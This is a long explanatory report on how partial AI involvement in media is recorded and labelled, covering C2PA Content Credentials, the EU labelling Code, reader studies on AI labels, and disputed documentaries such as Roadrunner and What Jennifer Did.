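C2PA's white paper gives an example record for a photograph from which someone removed a background tree. The first action is "opened", with a pointer to the original. The second is "edited", at 10:01:30 on 1 April 2025, with a fictional program called ExampleGenAI Studio. The edit's source type is "composite with generated media". Its "changes" field gives a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, starting 320 pixels from the left edge and 85 from the top. A free-text description records that the original content was a tree.

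The white paper doesn't give the size of the photograph. If it is 1920 by 1080 pixels, the rectangle covers

(415 × 390) / (1920 × 1080) = 161,850 / 2,073,600 = 7.8% of the image.

A viewer with the full record could outline the rectangle on the photograph with the caption "Generative AI removed a tree here", name the program, give the time of the edit and, if the record includes a thumbnail of the original, show the tree. A viewer with only the source type could display only something like "Edited with generative AI". It would display the same notice if the program had replaced somebody's face or invented the whole background, and adding "7.8%" wouldn't show whether the edit had removed a tree or replaced a face.

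The outline may also lead people to assume that the camera recorded the other 92.2%, which is another case of implied authenticity. The standard lets a program address this by setting a field called "allActionsIncluded" to true, which means the signer states that nobody did anything to the file beyond the listed actions. According to version 2.2 of C2PA's specification, if the field is false or missing, software may assume that there were other, unlisted actions. The white paper's example leaves the field out, so its record shows that AI changed the rectangle but does not establish what happened to the rest of the picture.

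A rectangle recorded in pixels can also mark the wrong area after the image is resized. If a website shrinks the photograph to 960 by 540 pixels and a viewer draws the old rectangle on the smaller picture, the outline would cover 31% of the image but less than a fifth of the patch that AI filled. The white paper recommends percentages for files that someone may later resize, though its own tree example uses pixels.

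### The AI-disclosure assertion

Version 2.4 of the specification adds an assertion about the AI system. Only the type of model is required, but optional fields include the model's name, an identifier, the scientific subject of the content and the level of human oversight. The assertion always accompanies a particular action or ingredient, so the newspaper could record one model for the photograph and another, with a different level of oversight, for the voice.

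Code that Google (2026) published to match version 2.4 lists three oversight values: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". The field holds only one value at a time, but the last two can both be true, and neither implies the other. For example, an editor might prompt a model to write the hospital summary and then check every fact in it.

The choice could matter for the EU's exception for edited text, which depends on human review. A record with "human_validated" would include the review, while one with "prompt_guided" would leave it out. But "human_validated" by itself doesn't show who checked the text, or whether they checked the facts or only the spelling. A publisher could add those details as extra metadata, which other companies' viewers might not display.

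### One kind of edit, two source types

The white paper is inconsistent about the source type of an AI edit. It gives the composite value to the action that removed the tree, but an earlier example gives the "fully generated" value to the action of opening an existing file and enhancing it with generative AI. The white paper defines that value as media made entirely by a model without existing media as its main input, which isn't true of an enhanced file.

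The specification doesn't settle the matter. Version 2.2 requires a value from IPTC's list, or one of two extra values for empty files and for data, but doesn't say which of them an edit should have. The implementation guidance from C2PA comes closer, stating that a program could record inpainting with the composite value. Hoffmann and colleagues give the definition of that value as "augmentation, correction or enhancement" with a generative model, which fits both of the white paper's examples. (The guidance also misspells the value as "compositedWith…", so a developer who copied it would write a source type that IPTC's list doesn't contain.)

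The other value is defensible if it describes only what the model contributed. That reading works well for a generated logo pasted into a photograph, because the whole logo is generated, but it works poorly for an enhancement, which has no separate element for the value to describe.

The inconsistency would cause simple software to mislabel files. A program that labels a file "AI-generated" whenever the "fully generated" value appears anywhere in the record would label a sharpened photograph "AI-generated" and the photograph with the missing tree only "edited with AI". Yet only the second shows a different scene. In the specification, "enhanced" covers changes such as noise reduction and sharpening, which don't alter the meaning. A program that read only the first action would report no AI in either photograph, because it would find "opened" with no source type in both records. It would be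 safer to treat a whole file as generated only when the "fully generated" value belongs to a "created" action, and to follow the record back through the file's parents.

### Gaps in a valid record

A program can leave out the "changes" field and still produce a valid record. C2PA's white paper allows this because some editing tools don't work within clearly defined regions. That is reasonable for a filter that adjusts the light across a whole picture, but a tool that can identify exactly which pixels it replaced may also omit the field. The specification treats a missing region as undefined, so a viewer can't tell whether AI altered one corner or the whole picture. EU law doesn't require providers to specify the region either.

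Material can also enter a file without a record of its own. If the picture editor pastes in a sky from a website, and the sky has no manifest, the editing program can still declare a source type for it, as it might if it had called the AI tool that made the sky. If the program has no information about where the sky came from, the record can list the sky as an ingredient with no source type. A checking program then reports "unknown provenance" but doesn't treat this as a failure, so the record as a whole can be valid even if the origin of half the picture is unknown.

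The standard also separates assertions the signer vouches for from those it only passes on. *Writing assertions and actions*, a developer guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes free software for the standard, calls these "created" and "gathered" assertions. ("Created" here is unrelated to the action of the same name.) An editing program can vouch for its own removal of the van. But the guide advises developers to leave assertions based on human input as gathered, and version 2.2 of the specification does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer. This weakens the record for contributions that software can't observe. If the reporter types in that a language model drafted the outline, the program can't verify it.

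Some contributions don't fit the standard list of actions, such as a model's choice of which four letters of complaint to quote. The newspaper could describe that choice in a custom assertion, as the broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada did with the caption of a photograph of voters in Mexico City. But according to Hoffmann and colleagues, the official online checker didn't display custom assertions in July 2025, so the fact-checker in their scenario had to run a command-line tool to read the caption.

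Viewing software also leaves out standard information. C2PA's design guidance recommends four levels of detail, so that people can look further if they want to. It allows some viewers to show only a fraction of the data, as long as they link to the rest. Someone looking at the photograph might therefore need two or three clicks to see the rectangle around the missing tree, even if it is in the file.

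### How records get lost

Records are often lost between the newsroom and the reader. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt metadata, and this is common on social media. A platform that keeps the metadata but resizes the picture still breaks the link between them, because the resized file has a different hash. To preserve the history, the platform has to write a new manifest that lists the old file as an ingredient.

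News organisations lose records too. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a trial by the news agency AFP, the camera maker Nikon and the watermarking company Imatag, in which AFP stored each original photograph with its credentials but sent a copy without them for editing and distribution. The researchers suggest that one reason could be that every later program would have needed to support the standard. AFP relied on a watermark in the picture to lead fact-checkers back to the original.

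The implementation guidance advises against replacing a record but accepts that a publisher may want to delete everything about a picture's capture and editing and keep only its own publishing details. Privacy can be a good reason to delete information, because a record may contain a location or the text of a prompt. The specification lets people redact individual assertions, but they must declare the redaction in the claim. The World Privacy Forum warns that products built on the standard could still override some of its privacy protections.

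Because a record can be lost in so many ways, a missing one is weak evidence about the picture. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a fact-checker receives an image of a person swimming among sharks, with no credentials attached. A search for similar images helps only because the database happens to hold another version that has a record. That record, signed by Adobe, shows a generative edit from June 2023 and includes a thumbnail of the original.

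### Valid signatures on false statements

A signature can be valid even when the signer is honestly mistaken about the content. In March 2024 the BBC published a video of people fleeing violence in Haiti and included its fact-checkers' account of the footage in the Content Credentials. The record that Hoffmann and colleagues reproduce includes a correction dated 28 March. The BBC had learned that a social media user had edited in most of the gunfire on the soundtrack from an older, unrelated video. It muted the passage and amended its captions.

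An impostor who obtains a company's signing key can also attach that company's identity to any file, and the resulting record passes every technical check until the company discovers the theft and revokes the key. An attacker who could feed data in between a camera's lens and its signing system could make the camera sign a generated picture as a photograph, even without the key.

An incomplete record may be the most dangerous false statement about partial AI involvement. A publisher could truthfully record that a tree was removed but omit that a face was replaced in another program. If the publisher also set "allActionsIncluded" to true, the signature would help prove who had lied, but only after someone had discovered the face replacement by other means.

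### Text without a file

A JPEG or PDF has room for a hidden record, unlike a paragraph in a chat window. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three solutions in version 2.4 of the C2PA specification. A web page can carry the record, or a link to it, in its HTML. Source code and other files that allow comments can hold the record in a comment. For plain text, a program can encode the record in invisible characters.

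These characters are called variation selectors, and they normally set which form of the preceding character is displayed. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can convert any record into a string of invisible characters. A 10,000-byte record would become 10,000 invisible characters, nearly as many as the visible characters in the 2,000-word hospital article.

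The string goes at the end of the text, so an email containing the whole article also includes the record. But if a reader copies only the summary at the top, which is the part that AI wrote, the copy doesn't include the record.

The method also conflicts with the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), written by two Unicode specialists, argues that the method violates the standard's requirements for variation selectors, the characters it uses. The paper concedes that the design is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. A later proposal at the Unicode Consortium would add guidance on the abuse of variation selectors to version 18.0 of the standard. Software that follows such guidance might reasonably delete long runs of them as suspicious, which would also delete the AI disclosure.

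### Support in cameras, editing tools and platforms

Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed support for the standard in July 2025. Leica and Sony were the first camera makers to adopt it, and Nikon, Canon and Fujifilm had added it to some of their models in 2024. Beta versions of Adobe's editing tools Photoshop, Premiere Pro and Express supported it. The image generators Firefly, Microsoft Designer and DALL·E attached records to their output. Google was working on support for YouTube and its image search, and LinkedIn and TikTok had products that used the standard.

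Products that supported Content Credentials didn't all do the same things. Leica's cameras only wrote records, while Google's software only checked them. The standard did not yet cover live streaming or plain text, but by January 2026 version 2.3 covered both.

Products also used different versions of the standard. In mid-2025 the main open-source software implemented version 1.4, while Google, YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok used version 2.1. The specification allows a checking program to ignore a feature from a version it doesn't support and process the rest of the record. Google, at least, has started on version 2.4, according to its code. But if the newspaper adds an AI-disclosure assertion to the hospital photograph today, an older viewer can skip the assertion and report that the credentials are valid, without telling readers that anything is missing.

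## Wording and placing the label

The Content Credentials of the hospital photograph can hold a rectangle, a time and the name of a program, but most readers will see only a few words beside the picture. Even with a complete provenance record, the newspaper has to choose those words and decide how much detail to put behind them, whether to attach them to the whole feature or to one element, and when readers will see them.

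### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Much of the research on wording builds on a finding about headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the label "AI-generated" on true and false headlines written by people or by AI. Readers were less willing to share labelled headlines and less inclined to believe them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* attributes this to participants thinking that AI had written the whole text. Kusters and colleagues also describe participants as assuming that no human had contributed.

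That assumption would be wrong about the hospital feature, and it could be wrong even about the summary, which AI did write. If the health editor checked the summary against the article, the label "AI-generated" is accurate, but a reader who takes it to mean that the summary was published without human involvement is mistaken.

Epstein and colleagues, whose work *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also reviews, found that people correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI, while "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" made them suspect that somebody meant to mislead them. If a newspaper removed a van from a photograph and labeled it "manipulated," the label would be accurate but would also suggest that the newspaper meant to deceive its readers.

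"AI-assisted" looks like the natural word for mixed work, and the people who drafted the EU's Code of Practice tried it.

### The EU Code's change of vocabulary

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, asked publishers to sort the content they had to label into two categories. According to the law firm Ashurst, "fully AI-generated" covered content that a system made autonomously, without authentic human input, and "AI-assisted" covered any combination of human and AI involvement. The *EU AI Act Unpacked update* from Freshfields, another law firm, lists beauty filters and removing objects from photographs among the draft's examples of AI-assisted content.

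The label "AI-assisted" was too broad. It would have covered both a portrait with smoothed skin and a genuine speech with an added sentence that the speaker never said.

The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025) calls for studies of whether people can recognise AI content with and without labels. It lists eye-tracking, surveys, focus groups and research on advertising labels as useful evidence.

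The distinction was gone by March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) presents its removal as part of an effort to simplify the commitments. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that this version no longer requires publishers to classify their content and focuses on how labels are designed and where they are placed.

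The three icons described earlier, which read "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" or just "AI", keep a version of the distinction. "Modified" is better than "assisted" because it describes what happened to the material rather than who deserves the credit.

The European Commission had the icons tested on users in several member states. People noticed all the designs, but they noticed and understood the icon better when a word such as "modified" accompanied the letters. Survey respondents said that explicit text made it clearer what kind of content they were seeing. This is good evidence for adding a word to "AI", but weaker evidence for any particular word, because the Commission's summary doesn't compare "modified" with "assisted" or report whether people who saw "AI MODIFIED" could work out what had changed.

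Ordinary users have come up with similar terms on their own. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports on focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States, who found partly edited images the hardest case. A few thought that background enhancements and filters needed no label, since people have used filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because it is hard to say when a subtle change has altered the meaning. Some proposed separate labels such as "enhanced with AI" and "edited with AI", though one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

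### Meta's "Made with AI"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used one label, "Made with AI", for both generated pictures and lightly edited photographs. In 2024, after users complained that the label was wrong on their pictures, Meta replaced it with "AI Info".

Facebook and other platforms read Content Credentials to identify AI images without relying on users' honesty. If a platform checks those records only for whether AI was used, it will give the same label to a photograph with one speck of dust removed by AI as to a landscape generated entirely by AI.

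"AI Info" is much harder to get wrong, mainly because it conveys so little. People who scroll past it learn only that AI had something to do with the picture. Meta fixed the false implication by moving the information out of the label and into details that people can open.

### How much detail readers can use

The EU Code has a similar arrangement. People must be able to recognise the icon at once, without clicking on anything. The European Commission also encourages publishers to add a second layer, interactive if possible, that describes what AI modified, such as a face. For the hospital photograph, the icon could read "AI MODIFIED" and the second layer "We used AI to remove a parked van."

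That sentence is the useful part of the disclosure, but it is optional. According to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, the first draft already anticipated an EU-wide interactive icon that could show which elements AI had generated or altered. The final Code leaves developing that icon to a voluntary task force, which will also look for common ways to describe the type of AI involvement.

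Kusters and colleagues studied how such details might look in a newspaper. (One of them, Abdallah El Ali, also helped draft the Code's labelling rules, according to his institute, CWI.) In March 2025 they asked ten designers, some of them researchers and others design students, to sketch disclosures for news articles. They left out journalists to keep the sessions focused on communication rather than newsroom workflow. The designers produced 69 distinct ideas, 29 static and 40 interactive. Some showed proportions with pie charts, bars or percentages, and others showed the steps of the work and who had done them.

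The researchers built four of the ideas into working prototypes and tested them on 32 readers.

| Prototype | What readers saw | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Text notice | A short description of the AI model, its contributions and the journalist's | Worst at showing the steps of the work; most often ranked last |
| Role timeline | Icons of a person and a robot in sequence, with text underneath | Clear and easy to understand, but inflated AI's share of mostly human articles |
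| Task timeline | Five stages of making an article, with a sparkle where AI took part and details on hovering | Most often ranked first, but inflated the human share of mostly AI articles |
| Chatbot | A menu of ready-made questions about the model and the journalist | Most informative, but hardest to understand |

The test used two BBC articles, each in two versions. For the mostly human version, the model GPT-4o wrote a headline and made small changes to the style. For the mostly AI version, it received only the headline and wrote a 400-word article. Every reader saw each version with each prototype, 16 combinations, and answered questions while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The disclosure always appeared below the article.

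With all four prototypes, readers could usually tell the mostly human articles from the mostly AI ones. The researchers conclude that the text notice was the least effective way to communicate the collaboration. It did worse than both timelines at giving an overview and worse than the other three designs at showing the steps. One participant said it looked like "a legal disclaimer". However, readers' ratings of how well each design showed who had contributed what did not differ reliably. That rating may be the one that matters for a newspaper with one retouched photograph, and the researchers accept that a simple text label may be enough for low-stakes articles.

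A less obvious problem with the timelines is that they can skew readers' sense of how much AI contributed. On the mostly human articles, the odds that a reader would give AI a larger role were about five times as high with the role timeline as with the chatbot, and about three and a half times as high as with the task timeline. On the mostly AI articles, the task timeline shifted readers towards seeing more human work. This second shift is less certain. The odds differed by a factor of 2.9 between the task timeline and the text notice, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 11, which includes no difference.

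Both shifts probably come from the drawings. The role timeline gives the robot an icon much like the person's, even if the robot only wrote a headline, and one participant said this made the work seem "half half". The task timeline divides the work into five stages, so a model that wrote the entire draft may appear to have done only a fifth of it. Counting stages has the same weakness as counting words. A timeline's layout can mislead readers about how much each contributor did, even if every statement in it is true.

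The interactive designs had practical drawbacks too. Trials with the chatbot took 150 seconds on average, against 110 to 116 for the others. Nine participants never noticed that they could hover over the task timeline for details. They were in a laboratory, answering questions about the disclosure, so readers of a real news site would presumably miss more. If the only mention of the van is in a hidden second layer, many readers of the hospital feature won't find out about it.

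### Labelling one part and what readers infer about the rest

The European Commission lets publishers label only the AI-generated or manipulated part of a text "where appropriate". For video, it encourages them to show the icon only during the fake segment if the rest is genuine. The hospital summary could therefore have its own label. This would stop readers from thinking that AI wrote the article, but it would also imply that the photograph and the voice are authentic.

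The best evidence for this effect comes from the survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, which asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge the claims in 24 simulated social media posts. Half the posts had human-made images and half had AI images, and half of each set made true claims. Some participants saw no labels, others saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and others saw labels that were missing from a third of the AI images and wrongly applied to a third of the human-made ones.

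The labels helped people slightly in judging false claims beside AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the images were labelled, compared with 82.1% when they were not. But the side effect mentioned earlier, more belief in false claims beside human-made photographs, was roughly as large as the gain, at about three percentage points based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. The coefficients also imply that belief in true claims fell by about five points when the claims had AI images.

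The Code's drafters intend labels to inform people about a claim's origin, not its trustworthiness, but participants treated "AI-Generated" as a reason to disbelieve a claim and the label's absence as a reason to believe it. The labels didn't make people more careful overall, and participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who didn't.

The faulty system most closely resembles a newspaper that labels its summary but not its cloned voice. Participants in that group were worse at rejecting false claims beside AI images than participants who saw every label. Labelling some AI elements seems to make an unlabelled one more credible.

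Altay and Gilardi, however, found no such spillover from labelled headlines to unlabelled ones. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a policy argument with no author's name. Of these participants, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. So readers don't automatically assume that a person wrote unlabelled text, at least when they have seen no labels on anything else.

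With short fiction, by contrast, readers judged unlabelled work much more like a human's than an AI's. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed people a very short story and asked how long it had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes if the story had a human author's name, 6 minutes if it had an AI's, and 75 minutes if it had none. Chance could explain the gap between the unlabelled and "human" stories, but not the one between the unlabelled and "AI" stories.

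None of these experiments tested how labelling one paragraph of an article affects what readers think of its photograph. The inference could be stronger within a single item, because readers may assume that a newspaper careful enough to label its summary has checked everything else on the page. It could also be weaker, if the label makes them wary.

AlgoSoc, a research programme, raised the same concern in a submission on the Code, warning that a missing label may mislead people into believing a human made the content. It proposed something like a quality label, with information about how AI contributed and what safeguards the publisher had. YouTube already has a positive label of a sort, "Captured with a camera", which it displays under a video if the Content Credentials support that description.

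A newspaper can combine the two approaches by describing the whole feature briefly and truthfully: "AI wrote the summary. A reporter wrote the article. We used AI to remove a van from the photograph, and the audio is a synthetic copy of the reporter's voice." This takes about 30 words, and readers don't have to guess about any element.

### Credits and levels

That notice works like the credits on a record, which name the singer and each player. The credits for a song with a human singer and a synthetic backing track could name the singer as usual and add "drums and strings generated with AI". A listener who cares about the voice would then know that it is human.

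The REAL rating, the 0-to-5 scale described earlier, gives a level instead. It would probably put this song at Level 4, along with a song in which a synthetic voice sings over a human band.

The table applies several formats to the hospital feature.

| Format | What the newspaper would publish | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Basic EU icon | "AI" | Which elements AI affected, and how |
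| EU "modified" icon on the photograph | "AI MODIFIED" | What the picture showed before the edit |
| REAL rating | Probably "Level 4", because of the cloned voice | That a reporter wrote all 2,000 words of the article |
| Credits by element | "Summary: written by AI, checked by the health editor. Photograph: AI removed a van. Audio: synthetic copy of the reporter's voice." | What happened to any element missing from the list |

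A level can be written as a single digit, which fits in the corner of a video thumbnail where a sentence would be unreadable. Levels also let people compare or filter thousands of works, which is difficult with free text. Goumiri and colleagues modelled their levels on those for driving automation, which replaced a vague argument about whether a car was "self-driving" with a description of how much the driver had to do.

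But levels suit mixed works less well than cars. They describe how much of a task the machine takes over, and driving is one task, while a newspaper feature consists of several with different audiences. A high level for one of these doesn't indicate the level for the others. The levels also combine different things. Level 4 can mean that AI contributed a lot or that it changed the meaning of the work, and a document copied from a language model stays at Level 5 however thoroughly a person edits it.

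The creator's answers contain more information than the final rating. The audio flowchart, for example, separates making the sound from drafting the lyrics or script. Publishing the visual, audio and text grades instead of only the highest would take two more digits, and would show that the hospital feature is rated Level 4 because of its audio.

Credits are harder to produce, because somebody has to know what happened to each element and describe it plainly. They can also grow as long as film credits, which few people read. A short label where space is tight, with credits one step away, is probably the sensible compromise for most publishers. Both the label and the credits depend on an honest account from the person who made the work.

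### When readers meet the label

The AI Act requires disclosure by the time someone first sees or hears the content, and the Code specifies where the disclosure should appear. For text, the European Commission suggests putting the label at the top of the page, near the headline, or in the publication details at the beginning. An image could have the icon in its top right corner. A video needs the icon at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements, and where possible at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the beginning, with reminders in long recordings where appropriate.

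The repetition is for people who join a broadcast late or see only a shared clip or screenshot. A reader may first see the hospital photograph in a friend's message, without the caption or the article, so the Code asks publishers to put the icon in the image itself or use an equivalent that appears to be on it.

Readers disagree about where to put the disclosure. Of the 32 participants Kusters and colleagues interviewed, 15 wanted it at the beginning, mostly because they thought people should know as soon as possible. Eleven preferred the end, and one of them said an AI notice at the top "takes away from the article". Another participant suggested a small icon above the article and the full explanation below it, which is close to the Code's two layers.

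Their experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it always put the disclosure at the bottom. The British experiment described below can't settle it either, because it put the label after the article. Its readers had already formed an opinion of the text when they learned where it came from, whereas readers under the Code would learn that first.

Readers can forget a label even when they see it first. Todasco and Cesare put the author's name directly above a story of about 200 words, and 43 of their 300 participants still couldn't identify the author afterwards, though 42 of those 43 had understood the story. If readers can forget a label that quickly, a newspaper has good reason to put each notice next to the element it describes, because someone looking at a photograph may no longer remember a general notice from the top of the page.

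The recording in the cloned voice could begin with a specific notice: "You are listening to a synthetic copy of the reporter's voice, reading the reporter's own words." This takes a few seconds, satisfies the requirement for a spoken notice, and keeps listeners from concluding that AI also wrote the article.

### What disclosure costs the publisher

Honest labels can make readers trust the publisher less. Kusters and colleagues call it a "transparency dilemma" when a disclosure meant to increase trust erodes it. The same phrase is the title of a 2025 paper by Schilke and Reimann. Whether publishers will voluntarily label small AI contributions depends partly on how much trust they lose by doing so.

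*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* tested an AI label on an unusually good sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024 they read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with a small icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Those readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The label didn't change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

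The penalty was therefore real but small. Before the article, half the participants had read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. This reduced the penalty, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite. Their figures imply a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and about 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that the explanation may have made AI seem normal, so the label was less of a shock. Since most people now know far more about AI than they did in 2024, the penalty may have changed too.

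Gallegos and colleagues found no reliable penalty for an AI label. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to no one. The arguments raised support by nearly 10 points out of 100, and the label didn't significantly change that effect, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the message. Almost 95% of those in the AI group believed that AI was the author, so they hadn't simply ignored the label. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

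The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that a label did not change support for the policy, and they disagree only about accuracy. The wording may explain part of that disagreement, because "an expert AI model" implies competence and the British label did not.

For fiction, Todasco and Cesare found small and unreliable differences in how much people liked the stories. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author, 4.52 with an AI author and 4.37 with no author named. With only 254 participants in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed slightly lower ratings for stories attributed to AI. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story they thought AI had written, but people who liked AI were not.

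Their result about effort may matter more for mixed work. Readers who saw an AI's name thought the story had taken minutes, and in every group the people who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. Suppose a novelist spends three years on a book and uses AI for one letter in chapter nine. If the cover has only an "AI" icon, readers may discount the novelist's own work as well as the letter. A note that AI wrote the letter should protect the rest, at least if Altay and Gilardi are right that readers mark down labeled work because they imagine AI produced all of it.

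None of these experiments tested that prediction. Kusters and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their more detailed disclosures would reduce trust as simple labels do. In their interviews, two participants said the visualisations gave them a more nuanced view, and one of these had thought an article was AI-generated before learning that it was a blend. But another said they wouldn't want to read an article on a critical subject if AI had created even part of it, and a precise disclosure of AI's small part would still put off a reader like that.

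Two participants said they might stop reading any outlet that disclosed its use of AI. That wouldn't necessarily help them avoid AI, because a rival newspaper could use the same tools without disclosing it and keep them as readers.

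## Documentary film and news photography

A few synthetic seconds can matter in a documentary because its audience treats each image and voice as evidence. If a documentary plays a recording of a man reading out his last email, viewers take it as evidence that he read it aloud and take his tone as evidence of how he felt. They would not draw those conclusions from a drama. Jennifer Petrucelli, who finds and checks archive material for films, told Cole in *The Dilemma of Documentary Proof* that audiences assume archive material in a documentary is authentic.

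Petrucelli co-founded the Archival Producers Alliance (APA) in 2023, after she and her colleagues saw film producers filling gaps in the archive with AI images. In an open letter that year, quoted in Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024), the APA warned that "the commingling of real and unreal taints all of it". That warning is too strong if viewers know which ten seconds are synthetic, because they can still trust the rest. But if they know only that something in the film is synthetic, they have reason to doubt any part of it. The APA also warned in the letter that other films and websites would pass on generated material as real.

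### Anthony Bourdain's voice

*Roadrunner* (2021) is a film about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who died by suicide in 2018. Nearly all of its narration is his real voice. In /Film's *'Roadrunner' Features Some Anthony Bourdain Voiceovers Created Using Artificial Intelligence*, the director, Morgan Neville, explained that his team had searched Bourdain's voiceover sessions, audiobooks, podcasts and radio interviews and put the best lines into a 500-page spreadsheet. Neville also wanted some lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded, so he had an AI model of Bourdain's voice made to read them.

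There were three such lines, lasting about 45 seconds in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain's voice are only a taste* (2021). The words were Bourdain's own, but the audio was AI-generated. The delivery was also partly the filmmakers' choice. Neville told GQ, as quoted by the trade publication NAB Amplify, that they had fed the model more than ten hours of audio and had to decide between Bourdain's speaking voice and his more theatrical "narrator" voice.

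Neville wanted the synthetic lines to blend in unnoticed, according to WWNO's *AI Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* (2021). He disclosed them in interviews published the day before the film opened. One was with Helen Rosner of The New Yorker, who had asked how he found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead* points out that most critics had filed their reviews by then. Its writer had suspected a reconstruction and still felt "duped".

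The disclosure was also incomplete. Neville confirmed the line from Bourdain's email to the artist David Choe, but told Rosner that viewers were "not going to know" the others. Simonite's *Are These the Hidden Deepfakes in the Anthony Bourdain Movie?* discussed which clips they might be. Neville had still not identified them in 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI*.

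Neville said he had the blessing of Bourdain's estate and literary agent, and told /Film that his team "weren't putting words in his mouth". He also told GQ that he had checked with Bourdain's widow. Ottavia Bourdain, who was separated from Bourdain, replied publicly that she was not the one who had said he would have been "cool with that". Rosner was fairly sympathetic to Neville. Dominic Lees, an AI expert quoted by The Daily Beast, said he could no longer watch a Neville documentary without thinking "You deliberately deceived me." Neville still thinks Bourdain might have approved, but he says he hasn't used the technique since and would hesitate to use it again.

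### The photographs of Jennifer Pan

The dispute over *What Jennifer Did* (2024) is harder to settle because nobody outside the production knows exactly what was done to the pictures. The Netflix film is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted over a 2010 plot to have her parents killed. About 28 minutes in, a school friend calls her "bubbly, happy, confident", and three photographs of her in a red dress appear. As 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* observes, viewers see her quiet and shaken in an interrogation room for most of the film, so the photographs are its visual evidence that she had once been different.

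In *Netflix Uses Seemingly AI-Manipulated Images in True Crime Doc*, Tangermann pointed out mangled fingers, misshapen features, an overly long front tooth and warped objects in the background. According to a post reproduced by Adweek, the credits didn't disclose any use of AI.

Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer of the film, gave the Toronto Star a different account, The Mary Sue reported. He said that the photographs were real pictures of Pan and that the production had altered the backgrounds to protect the person who supplied them. He did not say clearly whether anyone had used AI, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted on Slashdot.

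Grimaldi's account would explain the warped backgrounds but not the fingers or the tooth. Creative Bloq raises AI upscaling as a possible cause, which could explain all of these flaws. An upscaler enlarges a small or blurry picture by filling in plausible detail, so it can distort a hand in a genuine photograph. In that case the pictures would be AI-modified rather than AI-generated, and Pan may well have posed smiling in a red dress. Comparing the pictures with the originals would show whether this happened.

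The film also shows the pictures on a phone in a reconstructed scene and as prints on a shelf, according to Film Stories' *What Jennifer Did*. Den of Geek's *The Biggest Mystery in Netflix's What Jennifer Did Isn't Even the Murder* takes this reuse as a sign that the filmmakers probably weren't trying to make Pan look better than she was. That seems fair, but the reuse also means that the same image serves as a record in one scene and as a prop in another, with no signal to viewers that its role has changed.

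### Films with permission or a notice

*The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022) also used AI to voice a dead man's written words. Resemble AI (2022) built the voice from 3 minutes and 12 seconds of recordings from the 1970s and 1980s. An actor, Bill Irwin, read the lines, and the producers blended his readings with the cadence of Warhol's Pittsburgh accent, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The director, Andrew Rossi, had permission from the Andy Warhol Foundation. NAB Amplify reports that he added a notice a few minutes into the series after the row over Bourdain. The trailer also had a notice. In the wording given by Rolling Stone Australia, Warhol's words are "recreated in this series using an AI program" with the foundation's permission.

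*American Murder: Gabby Petito* (2025), a Netflix series, uses a synthetic voice to read the journals and messages of a murdered 22-year-old. It drew complaints despite carrying a notice and having her parents' permission. Newser's *Netflix Takes Flak Over Use of AI for Gabby Petito's Voice* (2025) reports that her parents had agreed to the voice, although her mother later called the result "weird". KSL's *Netflix's 'American Murder* reports that viewers found it unsettling. The notice was also poorly worded. As quoted in TechRadar's *Gabby Petito murder documentary sparks viewer backlash*, it described the entries as brought to life "in her own voice, using voice recreation technology". The second half of that phrase contradicts the first, and neither half mentions AI.

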